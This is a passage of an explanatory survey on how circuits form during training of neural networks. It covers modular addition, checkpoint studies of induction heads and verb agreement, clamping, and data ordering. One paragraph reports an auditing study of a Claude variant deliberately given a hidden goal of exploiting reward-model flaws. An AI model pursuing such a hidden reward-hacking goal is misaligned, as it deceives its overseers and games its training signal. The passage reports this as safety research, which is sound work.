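pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle of one step. For 1 and 7 the factor is |cos 90°| = 0, so every candidate gets the same score. A network can avoid this by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues cut a network with fixed attention down to one circle at a time and compared its outputs with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%.

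They then blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Among the networks that arranged the numbers in circles, those with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more mostly learned the clock algorithm, and the change between the two was sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

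Later work disputes this apparent evidence that one task can produce different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, examining all the neurons with the same frequency together instead of one by one. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same disc, the shape one gets by adding two points on a circle. The two designs also had nearly identical statistics across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

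Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding them first, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus is still related to the disc, because flattening it in a particular way produces the disc.

Whether two circuits count as different also depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow the same general plan. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together single out one. In the clock example, the 30° circle left 12, 1 and 2 close together, and the 150° circle ruled out 12 and 2. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their lists differently.

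Modular addition is now a weaker example of one task with two circuits than it seemed in 2023. Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the networks' outputs, so part of the disagreement is over how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm. But if their critics are right, we can infer even less about a circuit's origin from its finished form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained the two designs with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, and both learned much the same circuit.

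### The comparison with evolution

Biologists also study mechanisms shaped by a long process, and interpretability researchers have drawn different lessons from the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues write that simple training algorithms produce complex language models, just as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. They see this as a reason to build better instruments, and they compare attribution graphs to a microscope, which lets a biologist learn a lot about a cell without knowing its ancestry.

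Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks a model's training history matters too. *Interpretability Creationism*, her 2023 essay in The Gradient, uses that phrase for methods that examine only a model's final state. A structure in a trained network may be a leftover that no longer does its original job, like the human tailbone. It may be a side effect of training that was never useful. Or it may have mattered mainly as a step towards something else, as animals had to sense light before they could evolve complex eyes. An analyst who sees only the final network can easily invent a purpose for any of these.

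Saphra gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Some image-recognition networks contain neurons that respond strongly only to one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers stopped such neurons from developing during training, the network performed better, even though it seems obvious that the network needs them.

The pizza networks may contain another leftover. In one of them, Zhong and colleagues found three main circles and three extra ones. Numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a main circle sit close together on an extra one. The network got 99.7% of the sums right using only the main circles, and 16.7% using only the extra ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles formed early to make up for the pizza algorithm's weakness, and that weight decay later made them mostly irrelevant.

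They present this history as a conjecture, and other explanations also fit the final weights. All six circles together got every sum right, so the extra ones may still be needed for the last 0.3%, about ten of the 3,481 possible sums. Checkpoints could help settle this by showing whether the extra circles ever contributed more.

Saphra nearly made a similar mistake. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the results fell into separate clusters, some of which handled new kinds of text better than others. They suspected that training runs could get stuck in the worse cluster, but it might have contained slower runs that would have reached the better one with more time. The team couldn't rule this out from the final models, so they looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went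 on, which supported the idea that runs could get stuck, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

Saphra advises anyone who analyses a trained model to repeat the analysis on a few earlier checkpoints. She doesn't claim that training is literally a form of evolution, or that every question requires a history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew how these organs evolved.

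### Does an auditor need the history?

An auditor of a deployed model could argue that its training history is irrelevant, because its output probabilities depend only on its weights and the input. If one company trained a model for months and another copied the file, the two models would behave identically on every prompt. Anything in the training history that still affects behaviour does so through the weights, where an auditor can in principle find it.

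The Claude variant with a hidden goal supports this view. Its goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's replies during training. Lindsey and colleagues were surprised to find that its features for those flaws were active in every conversation, even when the flaws had nothing to do with the topic. They think the link between these features and conversations "most likely" formed during finetuning, the extra training that gave the model its goal. The finding would be just as useful to an auditor without this guess.

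The argument is correct for an auditor who can read everything in the weights, but no auditor can do this for a large model, since even a successful attribution graph covers only a small part of the computation. The training history can therefore help to check an uncertain explanation. For example, Saphra told Quanta Magazine that switching off a neuron may damage a model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should usually appear at about the same time in training. Such timing is evidence that the final weights can't provide, though it isn't proof, because two unrelated changes can coincide. Researchers have looked for such coincidences in both toy networks and language models.

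The argument also assumes that the weights stay fixed, but developers often train a model further. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found that a network can lose an ability it has already acquired. They start from the idea that a general circuit is more efficient than memorisation, meaning that it produces larger logits with weights of the same overall size. Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, but the general circuit does not, so the two should be equally efficient at some training set size.

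Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two behaviours that nobody had reported, and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network falls from perfect accuracy on new examples back to low accuracy. In "semi-grokking", it generalises late and only partly. Nobody could tell from the trigonometric algorithm alone that a network might lose it again. Understanding the finished circuits still helped, because efficiency is a property of circuits, but the predictions also required a theory of how training favours one circuit over another.

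A developer needs that kind of theory to plan the next model. If they find an unwanted circuit, they can try to suppress it in the current model. To keep it out of the next one, they have to know which data or training settings produced it, and whether it would have appeared anyway with a different seed. Researchers can't fully determine this from the record of a single run, because the result may have been due to chance. They need to compare several runs and do experiments that change the training itself.

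Researchers can rarely study how circuits form during the training of large models. Saphra says that even companies that give some access to a model's internals seldom release training checkpoints, and that access to multiple training runs is even rarer.

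## When do circuits appear during training?

Some smaller open models come with checkpoints. EleutherAI published 154 for each size of Pythia, a family of models meant for studying training, and the Allen Institute for AI releases them for its OLMo models. Researchers choose several checkpoints, run the same circuit analysis on each, and compare the results.

Comparing saved checkpoints can only place an event between two of them. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that 7% of the attention heads in OLMo 1B attended strongly to the first token of the text after 117 billion tokens of training. At the study's next checkpoint, after 264 billion tokens, 70% did. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the change could have been spread over the 147 billion tokens in between. Other events happen before the first checkpoint. OLMoE, a related model, already has induction heads at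 its earliest public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens.

The model's accuracy also changes between checkpoints. Ablation shows how much of an ability a model loses, so it reveals little about a model that hasn't acquired the ability yet. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measure a model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one and calculate

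necessity = (preference − preference after ablation) / preference

A random change of 0.1 gives a necessity of 3% if the preference is 3, but 100% if the preference is only 0.1. The researchers left the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of heads because of this instability. Gao and Gao tried their sentence-labelling task on six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but the model performed at chance on all six, so the results couldn't show when any circuit formed.

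Each checkpoint is also a separate model to analyse. Automatic scoring is fast enough to make this practical. Yao and colleagues needed about 40 seconds on one processor to score every MLP neuron in Pythia 1B at one token position. Manual work is much harder to repeat. The same researchers scored neurons in eleven training runs, but built a detailed circuit, partly by hand, only for the last checkpoint of one run. If each attribution graph takes one to two hours, tracing one prompt at ten checkpoints would take 10 to 20 hours, and repeating that for ten seeds would take 100 to 200 hours. Each checkpoint might also need its own transcoder.

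### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly in multi-layer models of many sizes, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their prediction error curves had a small bump.

Xu looked for these heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu tested each model at eight to ten checkpoints, using sequences of random tokens in which a pair AB appears once and A appears again later. A head counted as an induction head if it attended from the second A to B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

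In Pythia, the strongest head had an induction score of 4 after 1.1 billion tokens and 172 after 6.3 billion. This fits the window reported in 2022, but that whole window falls between the two checkpoints, so the test can't show whether the change was sudden. The head was already changing well before it passed the test, because its output began to vary in many more independent ways by about 0.5 billion tokens, when its induction score was still close to zero.

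In OLMo 1B, two of the three final induction heads passed the test after 10 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training. The third passed only at the last checkpoint, after about 3 trillion tokens, so by this test the circuit took all of training to reach its final form. The early date for the first two heads is better supported than the late date for the third. The third head's final score was 56, just above the threshold of 50, so a slightly different threshold could change its date a great deal. The paper's counts are also not quite consistent. Xu reports three induction heads by 23 billion tokens and writes that heads joined the set but none left, which would mean that all three final heads were already present by then.

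In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads lost the induction pattern and others acquired it later.

| Model | Head | Score when induction heads were first seen | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | Layer 5, head 7 | 164 | About 50 |
| OLMoE | Layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | Layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | Layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |

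Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the final checkpoint. In each model, only about a third of the heads found at either checkpoint were found at both.

To test whether the fading heads still mattered, Xu removed them early in training and again at the end. In Pythia, three of them had turned into attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little. Removing them lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points early on and made no real difference at the end. These results aren't directly comparable, because by the end the models got only 4 to 5% of the sequences right and couldn't drop by 10 points. But removing Pythia's final induction heads still lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so the test could detect heads that mattered.

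OLMoE's head 1 in layer 6 instead came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in finding a repeated pattern. Its induction score fell to 1, but removing it at the end of training still caused a drop of 3.1 points. An analyst who relied on the attention pattern alone would have concluded that this head had left the circuit. It is unclear how common this kind of change is, because only OLMoE showed it and each of the three models comes from a single training run.

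### Subject-verb agreement

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models of several sizes. Different heads took over the same functions as training went on, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. They analyzed circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, so they could have missed changes among individual neurons.

Yao and colleagues studied one of these tasks, subject-verb agreement, at the level of neurons. A model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences, so a model that always prefers "is" gets no pairs right. They studied Pythia 1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, trained with different seeds.

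None of the models could do agreement after 512 training steps, or about 1 billion tokens. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% after 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, and 91.7% at the end of training. Judged only by their behaviour, the models had finished learning agreement within the first 2% of training.

The neurons behind it kept changing. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect at the subject, such as "key", and looked for the smallest group that passed both the necessity test and a second test at a 50% threshold. The second test replaced the group's activity with its activity on the plural sentence and measured how far the model's preference moved towards "are". The table gives the size of that group in five of the eleven runs.

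| Steps | Tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | 410m, seed 1 | 410m, seed 9 | 410m, seed 3 | 410m, seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 555 | 462 | 472 | 491 | 446 |
| 8,000 | 17 | 42 | 85 | 47 | 35 | 349 |
| 18,000 | 38 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 14 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 105 | 41 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 35 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 31 | 6 | 58 | 30 | 255 |

These numbers are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only group sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them. The early drop is far too large to be an interpolation error, and it happened in every run, though more slowly in some. The later changes are less consistent across runs. The number of neurons needed kept falling in the run with seed 1, but with seed 9 it was more than twice as high at the end of training as at 18,000 steps.

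In most runs, the small groups were mostly subsets of the earlier, bigger ones. All 21 neurons in Pythia 1B's group at 18,000 steps were already in the group at 8,000 steps, and 18 were still there at the end of training. Training thus seems to have concentrated the task in neurons already involved in it.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb were less stable. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 did most of this work early in training. A head in layer 13 overtook them by 18,000 steps, and by the end it passed both tests at 67%, while the original leading head had fallen to 4%. Many of the neurons stayed in use but switched from one head to the other. The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models, and none of the ten kept the same top three.

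Seeds 3 and 4 show that a model can also replace almost all the neurons it uses for verb agreement. In both runs, prediction error jumped late in training, and the number of neurons needed for agreement rose at the same moments. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, then relearned it. Seed 3 kept the ability throughout, so behavioural tests alone would not have revealed that none of the 12 neurons in its group at 50,000 steps were among the 30 at the end.

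Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, spread-out circuit acts as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they say they haven't explained the change. So far, "scaffold" describes only the order in which the two circuits appear. Training a model in which the early neurons can't form could test whether the smaller circuit depends on the earlier one.

Li and Subramani measured how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to its task's common circuit as OLMo-2-1B trained. This share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The model performed close to chance on their tasks for most of training, so the early consistency isn't evidence that it had learned them. Perhaps the early model relied on the same few parts for every prompt. These findings don't contradict the result on agreement, because a circuit can become more concentrated without becoming more uniform from prompt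 to prompt, and the study also used different tasks and a different definition of a circuit.

### From copying to retrieval

A complex ability may develop in stages. Gao and Gao looked for the order of three steps in their labelling task, in which a model sees sentences with invented labels and has to label a new one. Each prompt had four examples, with either two labels that appeared twice each or four labels that appeared once each. When labels repeat, a model can do well by copying one it has seen twice. When no label repeats, it has to find the example whose sentence resembles the new one, or withhold a label and predict some other word.

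| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Favours the right label when none repeats | Never, up to 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

From these results, Gao and Gao conclude that copying comes first, then withholding, then retrieval, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The 7B model could already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint, so the evidence that copying came before withholding is from the 1B model alone. Only the 7B model learned to retrieve, and it did so after the other two. The
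full order combines these partial results, and is a reasonable guess if both models develop alike.

The evidence for retrieval is also weak. After 630 billion training tokens, the 7B model ranked the correct label above the wrong one on about 20 of 30 prompts. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

Gao and Gao argue that each part depends on the one before it, since a model can't withhold a label before it can copy one. This makes sense for copying and withholding, but it is less convincing that retrieval depends on withholding, because they also trained tiny transformers that retrieved labels without developing a signal for when to withhold them.

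Most of these dates describe when a behaviour appeared, and different heads could produce the same behaviour at different times. The main test of heads was on those that detect a repeated token. Removing sixteen of them from the 1B model at its first checkpoint destroyed its preference for the right repeated label, so they already mattered for copying. Their effect on withholding a label changed later. On prompts where no label repeated, removing them from the 7B model made it name a label more often early in training but less often at the end. Heads can therefore keep the same attention pattern while their effect on the answer reverses, presumably because the parts of the model that receive their signal have changed.

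### Following features over time

Heads and neurons have fixed positions in a model, so a researcher can find head 7 of layer 13 in every checkpoint. Features are harder to track. If a researcher trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one autoencoder has no connection to feature 500 in the next, and matching features by their activity is unreliable.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list of features for several checkpoints together. It reads the activity of all the checkpoints on the same text, computes one set of feature activations, and uses them to reconstruct each checkpoint's activity:

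activity at checkpoint c ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,c

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which all the checkpoints share, and dᵢ,c is the vector that the feature writes at checkpoint c. The length of this vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. For example, if a feature for plural nouns had lengths of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 at four checkpoints, it would have mostly formed between the second and the third.

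In 2025, Xuyang Ge and colleagues used crosscoders on Pythia checkpoints and found that most features began to form around the same point in training, and that more complex ones tended to appear later. That year, Deniz Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints at a time and estimated when each feature started to affect a model's answers on grammatical tasks. This is useful because a feature can exist for some time before the model uses it.

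Researchers can use crosscoders to find when thousands of features form without choosing a task for each one. Crosscoders don't directly show how the features connect, so a full history of a circuit would still require tracing it at each checkpoint. Because each feature's activation is shared across checkpoints, a crosscoder may also represent a feature that gradually begins to respond to different words as one feature fading while another grows, even though the model altered a single mechanism.

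### After the first stage of training

All the histories of circuit formation so far come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions or do particular tasks, and this training might not preserve a circuit found after pretraining.

In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared an early Llama model with versions that others had trained further, on a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. All of them used much the same circuit, and the further-trained versions did better mainly because they handled information about position better. In 2025, Xu Wang and colleagues found that further training left most of a circuit's parts in place but changed the connections between them considerably. So whether later training builds a new circuit depends partly on whether one compares parts or connections.

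Gao and Gao tested this for the labelling circuit. They had found 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B, and they used the same set in the version trained to follow instructions. With invented labels, keeping only these heads active at the final arrow preserved the right label's lead. Removing them did as much damage as removing every head.

What changed was how strongly the model answered. The researchers showed this with labels that mean something, such as "animal" and "food", used once correctly and once the wrong way round. Half the sum of the two results measures how far the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how far it follows the words' meanings. In the base model, the right answer led by 5.40 nats with correct labels and by 0.35 with swapped ones, which gives

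examples: (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.9

meanings: (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.5

In the instruction-trained model, the figures were 7.3 and 6.8. Both influences had grown about two and a half times, so their balance hardly changed. The old heads preserved 79% of the influence of the examples, compared with all of it in the base model. Heads outside the set also reduced the influence of word meanings much more strongly than before.

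This is good evidence that the old circuit survived, but the test is biased toward that conclusion because it starts from the old heads. A new search of the instruction-trained model might find other heads that now contribute to the task, and these could account for the missing 21%.

In a smaller experiment, Gao and Gao also changed the strength of existing parts by training Qwen3-4B for another 400 steps on similar tasks. Removing the heads that read the labels then did about three times as much damage as before, while the heads that suppress the most recent label did not change in strength. The researchers had expected prompts with many examples to strengthen those heads, but prompts with few examples produced the same result.

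These studies mostly support the view that further training alters circuits the model already has. But they examined abilities the models already had before that training. Studying an ability that first appears during further training would be a better way to look for a new circuit.

### What a date can tell us

Across the checkpoint studies, useful circuits can form early and then keep changing while the model's behaviour stays much the same. The points at which they first form are also more similar across models when measured in tokens than as a share of training. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both had induction heads by about 6 to 10 billion tokens, which was 2% of training for Pythia but 0.3% for OLMo. The percentage of training at which a circuit appears in one model is therefore a poor guide to when it will appear in a model trained on far more text.

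The studies differ on what stays constant. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm persisted while the heads changed. In most of the agreement runs, the main neurons persisted too, but in seed 3 they were all replaced. Some of this difference depends on how abstractly the circuit is described. "Carry the subject's number to the verb" fits every checkpoint after the model learns agreement, but a diagram of specific heads and neurons may be outdated a few thousand steps later.

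Knowing exactly when a circuit formed isn't enough to explain why it formed. In Pythia 1B, induction heads, the first attention sinks and subject-verb agreement all appeared between about 1 and 6 billion tokens into training. Based on timing alone, any of them could have caused the others, they could have shared a cause, or each could have developed independently once the model had seen enough text.

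The dates when components appear are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. In OLMo 1B, attention sinks became widespread more than 200 billion tokens after the first induction heads appeared, so the spread of sinks can't have produced those heads, though it could have affected how they changed later. Even this argument depends on the threshold for counting something as present, because a sink too weak to meet it might already have influenced training.

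## What causes a circuit to form?

To find out what causes a circuit to form, researchers change something about training and check whether the circuit changes too, because the order in which circuits appear doesn't settle the cause. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages in the training of a small transformer. The model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and the main change in the fifth is still unknown. If induction heads can't form until previous-token heads do, a model given previous-token heads from the start should form induction heads sooner.

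A full causal account would also let researchers predict, before a training run, how changing the data, the architecture or the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) would affect whether a circuit appears, roughly when, and in what form. For example, the claim that induction heads form because text repeats itself fits every run in which they have already formed. To test it, researchers need to predict what will happen to a model trained without that repetition.

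### Supplying part of the circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did the experiment with previous-token heads. They trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on a synthetic task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. For the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to look back instead of memorising them.

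Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one was correct. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

To find out what caused the wait, the researchers used a technique they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the activity of one part of the circuit with what a perfect version of that part would produce, and the rest of the model learned with this replacement in place.

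| Part supplied from the start | How the prediction error fell |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth, leaving only matching to learn |
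| The previous-token head and matching | Smooth, leaving only copying to learn |

Supplying the whole previous-token head made the drop much faster, but a plateau remained. The plateau disappeared almost completely only when the model had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts slow one another's formation: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the current character to its earlier copy, and copying the label. Earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

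A small calculation shows how three easy steps can produce a long wait. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). The model succeeds only if all of them work, so

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then raises a at a speed of

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three strengths start at 0.1, this speed is only about 0.01, because improving one part hardly helps while the other two are weak. The strengths take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, as the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.38. They take only 1.4 more units to reach 0.9, as the loss falls to 0.04. With b and c clamped at 1, a starts at a speed of 0.9 and goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, without a plateau. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with lists of numbers in place of a, b and c to decide what to look for in the transformer.

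They then changed the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the full circuit, so the ordinary loss curve couldn't show which part had caused the delay. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models, because the model has to copy more kinds of token, but they didn't run experiments on a language model.

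Clamping also showed that heads that look unnecessary in the finished model had helped it learn faster. The strongest induction head could solve 98% of the sequences without the others in its layer. When the researchers trained the model with only one head in that layer, it still learned the task, whichever head they kept, but more slowly. An analyst couldn't have discovered this benefit by removing the extra heads after training.

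The head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to form in the full model, as one might expect if the heads compete to form first. But the second head to form was one of the slowest on its own. So even in this tiny transformer, how fast each head learned on its own did not predict the final arrangement.

### Suppressing a structure in BERT

A year earlier, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) described interventions in the training of BERT, a 12-layer language model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to attend from a word to others directly linked to it by grammar, such as from a noun to its adjective. In normal training, this attention pattern appeared abruptly, and scores on a grammar test improved soon afterwards.

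To find out whether the grammar depended on the structure, the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The grammar test is to pick the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

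| Treatment of the structure | Prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The fall from 74% to 67% supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The model kept most of its advantage over guessing, so it must have learned some grammar in another way. The penalty stayed on until the end, so the model lacked the structure both while it was learning and when it was tested, and this comparison can't show which mattered.

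The same penalty can help or block a structure, depending on when the researchers remove it. When they removed it early, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. After longer suppression, the structure never formed in the usual burst. Removing the penalty about 6,000 steps in, around the time the model was picking up a different strategy, did the most damage.

Chen and colleagues expected that suppressing the structure early would help, because they thought it was crowding out other useful strategies. Their models improved slightly at first, but the gain was no longer significant after longer training.

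Both studies used models that are small by current standards. Researchers now study larger models, and they usually change the training data instead of overwriting or penalising parts of the model, because any developer can change the data.

### Which data lead to which circuit?

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) began this line of work by studying when models learn to use information in the prompt instead of relying on what their weights store. Models learned to use the prompt more when the training data had two properties. One was burstiness, meaning an item appears several times close together and then not for a long while, as a person's name does in a news article. The other was a large number of rare items. This makes sense because when a name rarely appears outside one article, looking back for it in that article helps more than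 memorising it.

When a few items were very common and many were rare, as words are in ordinary language, a model could learn both ways of answering. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, did not learn to use the prompt when trained on the same data, so the data alone are not a sufficient cause.

That work measured behaviour but did not identify circuits. Later researchers found that the behaviour isn't always permanent. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the ability to use the prompt disappeared with longer training. In 2025, Ryotaro Kawata and colleagues studied how data diversity affects whether a transformer learns an induction head or a shortcut.

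Researchers now also work backwards from a circuit to individual training examples. Let m be a measure of the circuit, such as how strongly a head shows the induction pattern. The simplest estimate of how one training example affects it is

change in m ∝ −(gradient of m) · (gradient of the loss on the example)

Suppose m depends only on the first of two weights and has the gradient (2, 0). Training on an example whose loss has the gradient (−0.5, 3) raises the first weight and therefore m, so the example's score is −(2 × −0.5 + 0 × 3) = 1. A second example, with the gradient (0, 4), causes a larger update, but its score is 0 because the update doesn't affect m. Practical methods also correct for how sharply the loss curves in different directions.

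In 2026 Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan applied this idea to parts of circuits in a method called Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA). *What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that MDA made induction heads form faster in Pythia models of several sizes. It also mentions a related method that traces training influence to rules of behaviour, and a study by Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz that separates the signs of induction heads from real gains in using the prompt. More induction heads do not necessarily make a model better at the task people want them for.

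The examples that build a circuit may not be the ones that matter most to it once it is finished. Chen, Cheng and colleagues used MDA scores to choose two sets of training examples, one with scores from a checkpoint when the circuit was forming and the other with scores from the end of training. After 1.2 billion tokens, a new model trained on the first set had about 2.6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than one trained on the second. Each set was used in only one run, but the result agrees with a separate check in which the early scores were the better guide before the circuit formed and the worse one afterwards.

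### Putting the right examples first

The same researchers then tested whether training on the right examples first has a lasting effect. They describe the circuit in three steps: binding, matching and transport. These resemble the parts that Singh and colleagues had clamped, which record the previous token, find the earlier match and carry its value to the output.

The researchers used a model with 350 million parameters to score the training text. They then trained two models with 1.485 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The two models had the same starting weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples. One model's training began with a selected 1.2 billion tokens, first examples useful for binding and matching together and then examples useful for matching. In the other model's training, these examples appeared at ordinary points.

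| Tokens seen | Perplexity, ordinary order | Perplexity, selected examples first |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 12.656 | 12.602 |
| 82 billion | 12.604 | 12.550 |
| 90 billion | 12.571 | 12.516 |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 |

At the end, the reordered model's perplexity was 0.4% lower, and the gap had stayed at about 0.055 over the last 25 billion tokens. Both models were improving very slowly late in training, so even a tiny advantage was equivalent to many billions of tokens. This is why the reordered model passed the other's final score after 82 billion tokens, 18% fewer, even though its perplexity was only slightly lower.

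In three pairs of runs with different starting weights, which stopped at 3 billion tokens, the gain was between 1.0% and 1.6%. An early benefit therefore seems real, but the evidence that it persists to 100 billion tokens comes from a single pair of runs. The researchers fixed the schedule after pilot runs but before the long run, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the final result.

They also varied the length of the selected prefix in runs of 3 billion tokens. Prefixes of 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0 billion tokens all gave better results than the ordinary order, and 1.2 billion was best. To test the order within the prefix, they trained a smaller, 160-million-parameter model on the same selected examples in three orders. The table shows its perplexity after 2.5 billion tokens, which isn't comparable with the figures for the larger model.

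| Order of the selected examples | All text | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and matching together, then matching | 7.669 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
| Both kinds mixed | 7.687 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
| Matching first | 7.702 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

The planned order was best overall but worst on web text. The differences are at most 0.7% in any column, and each row is a single run, so chance could explain part of them.

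Chen, Cheng and colleagues suspect that web text often depends on facts that are not in the passage, which a better reading circuit can't supply. In 435 difficult cases from web text, they turned the missing fact into a question and gave the models a relevant passage. The model trained in the ordinary order gave the right next token in 45% of cases and the reordered one in 42%, compared with 12% and 9% with shuffled passages. Both models could therefore use a fact when the passage supplied it. This is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't prove that missing facts caused the poor result on web text. The problem did not recur in the larger model. After 100 billion tokens, the reordered model was better on both English and Chinese web text, and Chinese web text showed the largest gain of the six kinds of text.

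It is less clear how the advantage lasts. The model trained on reordered data was better at matching early in training, but a test on a fixed set of heads found no such advantage at the end. Perhaps learning to match sooner helped the model learn other things. In a separate experiment with 350 million parameters, models that had started with the selected examples benefited more from later training on new facts. The most important heads in the 1.485-billion-parameter model also changed completely between the early checkpoint and the last, so the reordering sped up the learning of a function without determining which heads would perform it.

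### Proofs about simplified transformers

The calculation with a, b and c explains a delay, but it assumes that the three parts exist and describes only how fast they grow. Some theorists start from an untrained network and try to prove that gradient descent will build the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cites several papers that take this approach, including *How transformers learn causal structure with gradient descent*, by Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee (2024).

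Nichani, Damian and Lee proved that a simplified two-layer transformer learns an induction head when each token in its training sequences depends directly on the one before. This happens because the first updates to the attention weights are largest between positions that carry the most information about each other, which in these sequences are neighbours.

Suppose that each token is either X or Y and repeats the previous token 90% of the time. Neighbouring tokens then agree in 90% of cases. Tokens two places apart agree if both steps repeat or both switch:

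0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

At three places the figure is about 76%. The relation to the previous token is the strongest, so the first layer learns to attend to that token, which gives the second layer the information it needs to match and copy.

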